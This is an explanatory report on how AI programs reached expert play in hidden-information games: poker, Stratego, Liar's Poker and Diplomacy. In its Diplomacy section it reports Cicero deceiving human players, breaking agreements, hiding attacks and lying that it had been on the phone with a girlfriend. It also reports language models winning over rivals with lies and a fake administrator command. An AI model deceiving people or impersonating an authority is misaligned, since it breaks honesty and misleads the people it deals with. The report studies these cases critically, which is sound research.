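| Test game | No recalculation | Unsafe recalculation | Safe recalculation |
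|---|---|---|---|
| Two betting rounds, smaller version | 91 | 6 | 23 |
| Two betting rounds, larger version | 41 | 397 | 10 |
| Three betting rounds | 346 | 79 | 73 |
| Missing bet size | 1,465 | 148 | 119 |

The unsafe method did best in one game but made the program almost ten times as exploitable in another. The safe method helped every time. When the opponent used the missing bet size, most of the improvement came from no longer rounding the bet, and safety added relatively little. Libratus still used the unsafe method once per hand, when it first reached the third round, because the method often worked well and needed less preparation.

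### Libratus's win

Libratus played Kim, Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay in January 2017. After 120,000 hands over 20 days, it was ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 7.7. All four players lost to it individually, including Kim and Les, who had also played Claudico. If the hands were independent, the probability of getting such a result by luck was about 0.0002. The hands were not quite independent, since both sides changed their play during the match, but Libratus won by a wide enough margin that this hardly affects the conclusion.

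Libratus repaired its strategy overnight. In the first two betting rounds, it mostly followed its precomputed strategy and still rounded unfamiliar bets to sizes in its model. Each day it found the first-round bet sizes that its opponents used most and that were furthest from those in its model, and by the next morning it had calculated proper responses to about three of them. It did not try to learn the players' habits, so each repair also worked against anyone else. Libratus also randomly changed its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, which made its opponents keep adjusting.

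Tests against Baby Tartanian8, which won the 2016 computer competition, suggest that recalculating during play made Libratus much stronger. Its precomputed strategy alone lost by 8 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 15, so the two programs were about equal. With recalculation, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of 28. The comparison probably overstates the gain somewhat, because the precomputed strategy was coarse in the later rounds, where its makers never meant to use it. The tests did not measure the effect of the overnight repairs. In Communications of the ACM, Sandholm attributed the change since Claudico to much better algorithms.

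### DeepStack's weaker opponents

A few weeks before Libratus's match, a team from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague tested DeepStack, which recalculated its strategy at every decision. In the early betting rounds, it looked ahead only to the end of the current round instead of working through the rest of the hand. A neural network trained on millions of random poker situations then estimated what each possible hand was worth at that point. DeepStack could usually act in a few seconds on one graphics card.

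DeepStack beat 33 professionals from 17 countries by 49 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) over 44,852 hands. The researchers adjusted the results for luck with AIVAT, which estimates how much the cards and the program's own random choices helped or hurt it and subtracts the effect. This reduced the margin of error from 22 bb/100 to 4.

DeepStack's win was much larger than Libratus's, but its opponents were weaker. Brown, Sandholm and Amos, rivals of the DeepStack team, describe them as "non-elite" in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018). Few if any specialised in the two-player game. Only 11 finished the 3,000 hands the researchers had asked for, and two of them lost about 100 bb/100, more than the 75 they would have lost by folding every hand. Only the top three finishers won prizes, which may have encouraged others to gamble. The best of the 11 lost 7 bb/100, with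 a margin of error of 12, which is consistent with an even match. Phil Laak, who had helped to beat Polaris in 2007, lost 21 bb/100.

DeepStack probably played at a professional level, but its match doesn't show that it could beat the best specialists. The better date for expert play in the two-player game is January 2017, when Libratus showed that it could beat them.

### Six players

Brown and Sandholm next built Pluribus for six-player tables, the most popular form of the game. In two-player poker, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee doesn't hold with six players, because one player's mistake can benefit a second player at the expense of a third who has done nothing wrong.

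Players can also each follow an equilibrium strategy and still not be in equilibrium together, if their strategies come from different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* gives the example of a game in which several lemonade sellers each choose a place on a ring and try to stay far from the others. If the ring is a clock face and there are three sellers, standing at 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so is standing at 2, 6 and 10. But if the first two sellers follow the first plan and the third follows the second, they end up at 12, 4 and 10, which is not an equilibrium because two of them are close together.

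Nobody knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium in a game as large as six-player poker. Regret minimisation can still be run with six players, but it may not reach an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong human players consistently, so the evidence for Pluribus's skill is its results.

Libratus had always recalculated to the end of the hand, but that would have taken far too long with six players, so Pluribus looked only part of the way ahead. A chess program can do this by estimating the value of each position where it stops. In poker that can fail badly. In the first section's example, the pot and the bet are both 100, and an opponent who follows the equilibrium calls half the time. Bluffing with a losing hand then earns nothing on average, the same as checking it. A program that assumed the opponent would always play this way would assign the same value to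 never bluffing and always bluffing, although an opponent who noticed could exploit either one.

Pluribus instead assumed that each player still in the hand could choose among four strategies for the rest of it. One was the strategy it had calculated in advance, and the other three were versions of that strategy modified to fold, call or raise more often, respectively. In the example, only a bettor who bluffs with half the losing hands does equally well whichever way the opponent switches. Assuming that opponents can switch strategies therefore pushes the program towards balanced bluffing.

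Before acting, Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding. Otherwise it might have bet only with its best cards. Darren Elias, a professional who played against it, thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random, which people try to do but cannot do consistently.

### Pluribus's results

Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, took turns playing Pluribus in June 2019, five at a time. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands after adjustment for luck, with a standard error of 2.5. Facebook AI (2019), which worked with Carnegie Mellon on the project, estimates that the adjustment reduced the number of hands needed about tenfold.

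The evidence from this match is weaker than the headlines made it seem. The researchers used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning, and the result was significant, with a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that Pluribus was losing, would have roughly doubled that to 0.056, just missing significance at the 95% level. The humans' win over Claudico, which Carnegie Mellon had called a tie, also fell just short of that level.

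In another experiment, Elias and Chris Ferguson, a former world champion, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Together they lost an average of 3.2 bb/100, with a standard error of 1.5. Luck is unlikely to explain both results. But Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this format, later lost only 0.5 bb/100 under the same conditions, with a standard error of 1.0. Pluribus was probably better than most of the professionals it played, but there is little evidence that it was better than Loeliger.

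Its results also stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the players had not found a weakness to exploit, though they might have with more time. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 after first losing to them.

### Computation and dates

The table compares the four programs' main matches. Computation covers preparation for the match and is measured in core-hours (one processor core working for an hour). DeepStack's figure leaves out about half a year of computation on graphics cards.

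| Program | Opponents | Hands | Result in bb/100 | 95% margin of error | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 two-player specialists | 80,000 | −9.2 | about 9 to 11 | 2 to 3 million |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +48.6 | 4.0 | 1.5 million |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 two-player specialists | 120,000 | +14.7 | 7.7 | about 15 million |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | +4.8 | 4.9 | 12,400 |

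Sandholm gave the figures for Claudico and Libratus in TOP500's *Bridges Supercomputer Used to Build AI Model for Beating Humans at Poker*. The Libratus figure depends on what it includes. Brown and Sandholm's breakdown in *Libratus* adds up to about 25 million core-hours: 13 million for experiments and evaluation, 6 million for the precomputed strategy, 3 million for recalculation during play, and 3 million for overnight repairs. Pluribus's 12,400 core-hours cover only its precomputed strategy, so the fairest comparison is with Libratus's 6 million, which is almost 500 times as many.

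Pluribus also needed less hardware than Libratus, using one supercomputer node per game instead of 50. In the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess*, Brown said that nobody had expected a multiplayer program to need so few resources. The reduction came mostly from better algorithms. In 2018, Brown and colleagues had already used limited lookahead on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory to beat two leading two-player programs. According to Facebook AI, the older methods could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computation.

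Two-player no-limit programs took about nine years to go from novice to expert play if 2008 is the right starting date, or closer to eleven counting from 2006, when the annual competition began. The last stretch, from Claudico's loss to Libratus's win, took less than 21 months.

That last stretch could have been longer or shorter. Claudico was the first no-limit program to play specialists of this calibre over so many hands, and it lost by little enough that luck might explain the difference. An earlier program would probably have lost more clearly, which would put the start of the stretch before 2015. The stretch could also have ended before 2017. Baby Tartanian8, in its 2016 form, lost to Libratus by only 6 bb/100, while the professionals lost by almost 15, so it might already have been good enough to beat them. But people can find weaknesses that another program would miss, and Baby Tartanian8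 never played a comparable match against professionals.

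## Stratego and Liar's Poker

Two-player poker programs took roughly a decade to go from novice to expert play, and Pluribus later needed far less computation than Libratus. Stratego programs took longer, and the one that beat the best human player was also much cheaper than its predecessor. The record for Liar's Poker is too short and sparse to show how long programs take to go from novice to expert play.

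In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces stand, but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, the players reveal both, and the higher rank usually captures the lower. A player can bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong to make the opponent retreat. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, so a player may have to keep up the bluff for hundreds of moves, and each move gives the opponent another clue. A hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways.

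### Weak programs and DeepNash

A home computer version of Stratego with five skill levels went on sale in 1990. According to Maastricht University's undated project page *Stratego*, people could often beat Stratego programs easily because of the bluffing. In 2007 Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, wrote a master's thesis about a program called Invincible. Tunru (2012), in *Feasibility of Applying a Genetic Algorithm to Playing Stratego*, looked for a way to match skilled people but produced a program that could only match other programs. In 2022, existing methods still barely reached amateur level.

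*Could a Stratego AI best human players?* (2017), a post on a Stratego blog, predicted that people would stay ahead at bluffing. But it pointed out that a program could play millions of games in the time a person takes to play seven or eight.

DeepNash, which Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, learned this way, playing against itself and gradually making winning moves more likely. But bluffing can make the two copies' strategies swing back and forth without improving, as the bettor's and caller's did in the poker example.

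Counterfactual regret minimisation averages out these swings, but it has to store totals for every decision point, and Stratego has too many for that. DeepNash instead used a neural network and a penalty for departing from a reference strategy. Once play settled, the current strategy became the new reference and the process repeated.

A simple version of the penalty shows how it steadies the learning. Suppose that bluffing currently earns d chips more than not bluffing, that the reference strategy bluffs half the time, and that τ is the strength of the penalty. The program then does best by bluffing with probability

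1 / (1 + e<sup>−d/τ</sup>).

Without a penalty, a copy should always bluff if bluffing gains it any chips at all. If the gain is 25 chips, it should bluff only 56% of the time when the penalty's strength, τ, is 100, but 99% of the time when τ is 5. A strong penalty therefore damps the swings by making each copy react mildly to the other, while a weak one allows more precise play.

Google DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash won more than 97% of its Stratego games against the best earlier programs. In April 2022 it also won 42 of 50 games against people on the website Gravon and reached the site's all-time top three.

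The Gravon result is weaker evidence of expert play than it looks. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain that most players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and its final 2022 ranking listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents were far from the top and did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses that it would repeat. Sokota's team built a rival program, but DeepNash's later record supports their criticism. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. It was a strong player, but not yet an expert by the standard used for poker.

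### Ataraxos

The rival program, Ataraxos, learned by self-play, using one neural network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Both networks learned from the results of the same games. Like DeepNash, Ataraxos used penalties to keep the learning stable. It began with strong penalties and large changes of strategy, then reduced both. The program remained a poor player when the researchers weakened the penalties too slowly, but if they did so too fast, it improved quickly at first and then became too predictable and often easy to exploit.

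Ataraxos learned when to bluff without being told. People who played it found its pieces unusually hard to identify from their movements. It used some common bluffs less often than people do, but tried others that people consider too risky. It enclosed its flag with bombs in about two-thirds of its arrangements and left it less protected in the rest, so opponents could not rely on the bombs to find the flag.

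Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also searched during play. Libratus's search had worked out a strategy for every hand the players might hold, which is impossible with Stratego's 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements of pieces. Ataraxos instead used a third network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it sampled plausible arrangements, played out its options up to 40 moves ahead, and averaged the results. It then raised the probabilities of the better moves and picked one at random according to those probabilities. This took about 1.3 seconds per move.

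Sokota and colleagues measured the benefit of search in Elo points, a skill rating based on wins and losses. Search raised the rating from 2,095 to 2,218, which corresponds to scoring about 67% against the version without search. But when they removed the penalty that kept the search close to the original network's strategy, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the program without search. The search was based on the assumption that opponents would play like Ataraxos, and it exploited quirks that other players did not share.

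The program also did better with search against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. They played two 50-game series of Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Without search, the program won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3. With search, it won 31, lost 14 and drew 5, although Niemeijer had already had 50 games to study its style. The difference could be luck, but it is about as large as the Elo ratings would suggest. Most of the program's strength came from self-play.

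In full Stratego, Niemeijer played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks in 2025. He had been ranked first in the world for more than 600 weeks. The researchers paid him extra for each win or draw and told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two had been equally good, Ataraxos would have had about a 0.03% chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. That calculation treats the games as independent, which they were not, but Niemeijer's freedom to adapt should have helped him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 World Championship.

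The two programs never met. When Sokota's team proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU v3 units for 2 to 3 months | 16 H100 chips for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
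| World Championship demonstrations | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Stratego's crossing time is 18 years counting from Invincible in 2007, or 35 counting from the home-computer version of 1990. Both starting dates are uncertain because there is little record of how early programs did against ordinary experienced players. The end date of 2025 is much firmer. It would move to 2022 if DeepNash's Gravon result counted as expert play, but the losses in 2023 are a good reason not to count it. About two years passed between those losses and Niemeijer's defeat, slightly longer than the gap between Claudico and Libratus.

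### Solly at Liar's Poker

Wall Street traders played Liar's Poker with the serial numbers on dollar bills. Each player sees only their own digits and bids on how many times a digit appears across all hands. The next player must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can let the bid stand or replace it once with a higher one, called a rebid. The players then count the digits, and the bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid succeeds or pays each of them one unit if it fails.

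Suppose two players each hold three digits, drawn at random from 1, 2 and 3. Someone with 2, 2 and 1 who bids "three 2s" will be right if the opponent has at least one 2, which happens 70% of the time. The same bid from someone with 1, 1 and 3 is a bluff, since it is right only 4% of the time. But an opponent with two 2s might believe it, raise to "four 2s" and lose. With more players, a bluffer has to mislead several people, any of whom may hold the digit being bid on.

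*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) describes Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. The researchers knew of no earlier published program for the game, though programs already existed for Dudo, a similar game played with dice. Solly used DeepNash's learning method with a small network of two hidden layers, each with 256 units. It trained by playing billions of hands against itself and did no search during play. The method has strong guarantees of approaching an equilibrium in two-player games. These guarantees do not extend to three players, but Solly still became harder to exploit as it trained on the three-player game.

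To save computation, Solly was trained on small versions of the game instead of the traditional version with eight digits per player. Its human opponents came from a group of seven people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. The players estimated that they had each played 40,000 to 50,000 hands in their lives.

| Version | Hands | Hands Solly won | Solly's profit per 100 hands | Standard error |
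|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three digits each | 100 | 48% | −4 units | 10 |
| Two players, five digits each | 100 | 55% | +10 units | 10 |
| Three players, three digits each | 100 | 54% | +17 units | 15 |

Dewey and colleagues describe Solly as the first AI to defeat elite players at reduced-format Liar's Poker, but none of these results rules out luck. In the three-player game, a difference at least this large would occur 27% of the time between equal players. Even if Solly's true advantage were 17 units per 100 hands, about 300 hands would be needed to distinguish it from zero at the 95% level. The results are consistent with Solly being as good as its opponents, or somewhat better or worse.

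Solly bluffed differently from the human players. In the three-player game, it rebid in about 33% of hands, often as a bluff, compared with about 8% for each human. The language models GPT-4.1 and o3 generally played as if nobody was bluffing, and they lost to Solly, winning 40% and 45% of 1,000 hands respectively.

Solly also had weaknesses that its human opponents may not have found. A program trained to beat it in the smallest two-player game won 12 units per 100 hands over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 3. An equilibrium strategy would have broken even on average if the players took turns starting.

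Liar's Poker has no crossing time yet, because there is no earlier novice program to start from and Solly has not been shown to beat specialists. The 2011 Dudo program was hardly a novice, since it already calculated nearly optimal play for two players. Counting from it would give 14 years to rough equality with experts in 2025.

### Why the later programs cost less

Ataraxos cost roughly 500 times less to train than DeepNash. Part of the saving came from better chips. An H100 costs about as much per hour as a TPU v3 but does several times as many calculations, so computation fell by less than cost. But Ataraxos also learned from about a thirtieth as many games, which faster chips cannot explain. One improvement was to train only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and the final program stronger.

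DeepNash therefore did not fall short for lack of computing power. A 2022 estimate that expert Stratego would need even more would have been too high by a factor of hundreds. Computing power is a poor guide to when a program will reach expert level, because a better method can arrive at any time and greatly reduce the amount needed.

The $8,000 covers only the final training, not the researchers' time, their failed experiments or the earlier work they built on, including a learning method that Sokota and others published in 2023. Experiments and evaluation made up about half of Libratus's computation, so the full cost of Ataraxos was probably much higher. But the DeepNash estimate also covers only training, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

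Training was also cheap for Generals.io, an online war game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play it in seven days on four graphics chips. The program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. They too saved computation by training only on the most informative moves.

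Once researchers had a method that worked, Ataraxos went from random moves to expert play in about a week of training. Most of the 18 or more years that Stratego took were spent finding that method, and few people were looking for it.

That speed depended on Ataraxos's simulator, which could update about 10 million board positions per second. The rules determined who had won each game. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work on other problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. A person's response to a promise or a lie is much harder to simulate.

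## Diplomacy, without and with conversation

Diplomacy is harder to learn by self-play than poker or Stratego, because players need help from people who may not keep their word. By 2022, programs chose moves about as well as expert human players, both with and without conversation. There is much less evidence that any of them could match experts at deceiving people in conversation.

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Each player starts with three or four armies and fleets, and can build more by capturing supply centres. Each turn, the players write orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. They can order a unit to hold, move, or support another unit, including a rival's. Fleets can also carry armies across water.

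Players need each other because of the support order. An attacker needs one supporter to dislodge a lone defender. Suppose England promises to support a German attack on a province held by a single French army. The rules don't enforce that promise. If England keeps it, Germany wins by two units to one. If not, the attack fails, and England may have used the turn to enter a province that Germany left empty.

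In the standard version, players negotiate in private before each turn. The "no-press" version bans messages, but players can still signal through their orders, as Paquette, Lu and colleagues explain in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019). For example, Russia might order its army in St Petersburg to support an attack from Paris on London. The order is impossible because London is too far away, but it suggests that France attack England. Players coordinate less effectively through such signals than through conversation. In human no-press games, about 8% of support orders for a rival's unit made the difference between success and failure, compared with 24% in games with private messages.

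Many games end in a draw. A common rule then scores each player in proportion to the square of their number of supply centres, so three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would get 61%, 24% and 15%. The average score across all seven players is always one seventh, or 14.3%, and a program has to score above that to be better than its opponents.

### Learning from human games

Early no-press programs followed hand-written rules. Dumbbot gave every province a value and coordinated its units. Albert, the strongest of these programs, estimated each order's chance of success and formed alliances even without messages.

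Paquette and colleagues replaced the rules with DipNet, a neural network that learned from more than 150,000 human games to predict the orders a person would give. One DipNet playing six copies of Albert won 29% of its games, while one Albert playing six copies of DipNet won 6%. Paquette's team tested DipNet only against other programs.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, which added planning. SearchBot also started from a network that imitated people, but only those with above-average ratings. On each turn, the network proposed likely sets of orders for all seven players, and SearchBot used regret matching, the rule at the core of the poker programs, to look for an equilibrium. To keep the search manageable, it assumed that everyone would play like the imitation network from the next turn onwards.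 A turn typically took 2 to 20 minutes on one graphics chip.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy and scored 26.6% on average, with a standard error of 3.2. It ranked 17th among the site's 901 no-press players. This is good evidence of strong play, but its opponents were ordinary site users, not a team of specialists like the one Libratus faced.

Gray and colleagues also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. In each game, one of them played against six copies of the same program. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet and 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation network, but only 5.7% against SearchBot itself, well below an even share. Each figure comes from only 35 games, but the differences are large.

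This test may have overstated SearchBot's skill, however, because six copies of a program share the same habits and the human is the only outsider. Results from a program called DORA showed how much this can matter.

### Why self-play was not enough

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained DORA entirely by self-play. It reached superhuman level in a two-player version, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, six copies of DORA easily beat a single program that had learned from human games, but one copy did poorly against six such programs.

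With seven players, a strategy from one equilibrium may do badly among players who follow another, as happened to the lemonade sellers. People might, for example, leave a shared border empty as a sign of peace, while copies of a program might keep units there and still cooperate. A person facing that program would probably take the units as a threat and attack. More computing power would not solve the problem, because self-play contains no information about which customs people follow.

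Paquette and colleagues had already seen a hint of this. After further training by self-play, DipNet supported other powers slightly more often, but its support was decisive only about half as often as before.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but penalised strategies for departing from human behaviour. DeepNash used a similar penalty in Stratego, but its reference strategy kept changing. Here the reference was a fixed imitation of human players. If people choose an action a with probability τ(a), and the action is worth u(a), then the strategy settles on choosing it with a probability proportional to

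τ(a) × e<sup>u(a)/λ</sup>,

where λ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that in some position people support their neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and that attacking would raise a player's expected score by two percentage points, or 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the formula gives a 12% probability of attack, slightly above the human rate. If λ is 0.01, the probability is 45%, and if λ is 0.001, an attack is almost certain.

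The new program, Diplodocus, planned as if λ varied among the other players from 0.0001, at which a player would take nearly any advantage, to 0.1, at which a player would stick to custom. For its own moves, it used 0.0001 on every turn but the first. It therefore predicted fairly human behaviour from its opponents while mostly playing to maximise its own score.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew a program was playing but not which player it was. The two versions had average scores of 27% and 26% over 50 games each, with standard errors of 4 percentage points, and ranked first and third on a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games.

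The margins of error are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus was better than the best human players there. But three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and the one they would most like as a partner.

### How Cicero decided what to say

Gray and colleagues trace AI research on Diplomacy to Diplomat, a negotiating program that Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann described in 1988 and at greater length in 1995. Many later programs negotiated in an artificial language with 14 levels of complexity. At the level numbered 20, a program could propose peace, an alliance or a set of orders. Programs could use this language to bargain with each other, but not to chat with ordinary players in English.

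Meta's program Cicero could negotiate with other players in conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) describes how it combined a Diplodocus-style planner with a language model. The model had 2.7 billion parameters and trained on nearly 13 million messages from webDiplomacy games.

Cicero began by estimating what a person in each other player's position would probably do, given the board and that player's conversation with Cicero. It then adjusted the estimate towards moves that would benefit that player. It had no separate lie detector. If England promised to withdraw, the initial estimate made a withdrawal more likely, but the adjustment could reverse this if England stood to gain by staying. Cicero also took account of what each player had heard, so if it had arranged an attack with an ally, it predicted the victim's moves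 on the assumption that the victim did not know.

Cicero then chose the orders that would do best against these predictions, with a small penalty for moves that a person would be unlikely to make after the same conversations. In one example, it played France and offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English withdrawal at 85% and pulled back its own fleet. When England instead replied with hostility, Cicero attacked Edinburgh. When England agreed only on condition that France also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies where they were, because moving them would have left France too exposed.

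Next, the language model wrote messages to fit the plan. It received the orders that Cicero meant to give on the current turn, along with orders for the other player. For the other player, Cicero picked whichever reasonably likely move would help Cicero most. For example, if Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italian help, the model might write a message requesting Italy's support there. To teach the model to match messages to moves, the researchers had used a second model, trained on exchanges that seemed truthful, to label each human message in the training data with the moves it implied.

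Finally, Cicero filtered the messages. A set of 16 classifiers checked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removed messages that did not match the plan. A third estimated how the other players would respond to each message and blocked it if the response would hurt Cicero, for example because the message gave away an attack. Cicero replanned every time it sent or received a message, and when time ran out it played its latest plan.

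Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its opponents did not know they were playing a program. One voiced a suspicion after a game, but nobody in the league identified Cicero as a program. Its average score was 25.8%, and it came second among the 19 players who played at least five games.

Meta emphasized that Cicero scored more than twice the human average of 12.4%. That average was low partly because Cicero took so many of the points. Cicero scored 1.8 times an even share of 14.3%, about the same as SearchBot and Diplodocus managed without talking. This comparison is rough because the scoring rules and opponents differed, but it shows no sign that conversation gave Cicero an extra advantage over people. Conversation may only have kept Cicero from falling behind in a game where everyone else could talk.

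### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that their controls made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, a news account on the USC Institute for Creative Technologies website, reported instead that Cicero had learned on its own to balance deception and honesty. Park and colleagues called Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*.

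The evidence comes from transcripts of Cicero's games. In one, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend them if anyone moved there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. It also agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.

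Cicero also told a lie unrelated to strategy. After its servers failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Its language model had learned from people's messages, so it may have just produced an excuse a person would give. The lie could still have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

The disagreement is partly about what honesty requires. Meta tried to make each message match Cicero's plan at the time. Park and colleagues also expect a player to keep its promises. Cicero's design did little to ensure that, since Cicero could change its plan after any message without having to warn an ally.

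The design did not fully meet even Meta's standard. It tied messages to Cicero's real plan only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model worked from a prediction of what a person would do, so a promise about those turns might never have reflected anything Cicero was going to do. This could explain the false assurance to England about how Cicero would respond to a later invasion. The filter that blocked messages likely to hurt Cicero's position also hid attacks from their victims. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), a paper that proposes a framework for classifying such research, counts Cicero as deceptive because of the false beliefs it caused, while accepting that its makers neither wanted nor expected this.

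The transcripts show that Cicero sometimes deceived people and sometimes benefited from it. They don't show that it was an expert liar, because Park and colleagues chose striking cases and did not compare how often Cicero and human players lied.

### Strong tactics, weak persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, which took the remaining places. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so if every player had been equally good, it would have won about 14 games on average, and its probability of winning 20 or more would have been about 1%.

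The human players wrote down their intended orders before each negotiation and marked their own messages as true or false. The researchers counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the other player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. They also trained a program to detect broken promises.

| Sender and receiver | Messages flagged as broken promises | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
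|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero seems to have broken fewer promises than human players did, and it changed people's minds about half as often. The figures for promises are rough because only about half of the messages that the detection program flagged were really broken promises, and the program missed cases where a player agreed to an alliance in general terms and then betrayed it.

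People nevertheless marked 14% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7% of messages from other people. They reported lying to each other in 45 messages, and the receivers recognised only five of those lies. People lied more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

This suspicion makes the persuasion results harder to interpret. Unlike the league players of 2022, these people knew they were playing against a program, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were Cicero. They may have ignored its suggestions because they distrusted a machine, even when its messages were as persuasive as a person's. The gap in persuasion would probably have been smaller if they had not known a program was playing.

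Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, using different kinds of messages. Messages limited to discussing moves helped most, but they gained a player only 0.2 supply centres over sending random old messages, and the true effect could well be zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. The results show that Cicero could play well without relying on conversation, though talking may still be useful against people, who may respond to it differently.

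On this evidence, Cicero was an expert at tactics but not at deception, which it used only occasionally. However, Meta had trained it on exchanges that seemed truthful and had tied its messages to its plans, so the low rate of broken promises partly reflects what Meta wanted. A similar program built to lie whenever lying helped might have been much better at deception.

Cicero's tactical skill may also help expose lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) tests a method that compares the moves a player proposes in a message with the moves Cicero predicts. If the two don't match, the proposal may be a trick.

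### General language models as diplomats

Cicero's language model was trained specifically on Diplomacy. In 2025 researchers began to test whether general language models could play the full game without such training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the board and a list of legal orders. Each model they ranked played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral.

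Larger models generally did better, but even they made basic errors, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. The instructions also mattered a lot. Devstral-Small won three of ten games with the standard prompt and nine of ten when told to attack and never sit still.

The two best models were OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2, which scored about equally well with messages. Without messages, o3 was clearly better. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 formed such good relationships that it became reluctant to take territory from its allies. Similarly, in *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's earlier model o1 ended up with far fewer supply centres when it had to negotiate. Its messages nearly always matched its stated aims, but it coped badly with the volume of conversation. An expert deceiver would gain from talking, so these results are signs of weakness, at least in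 models of that generation.

Duffy and colleagues also tested lying directly. They set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Sending a fake command from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these methods and improved relations more than twice as much. But the listener was always Mistral-Small, another small model, and a person would be unlikely to obey a rival's message just because it claimed to come from an administrator.

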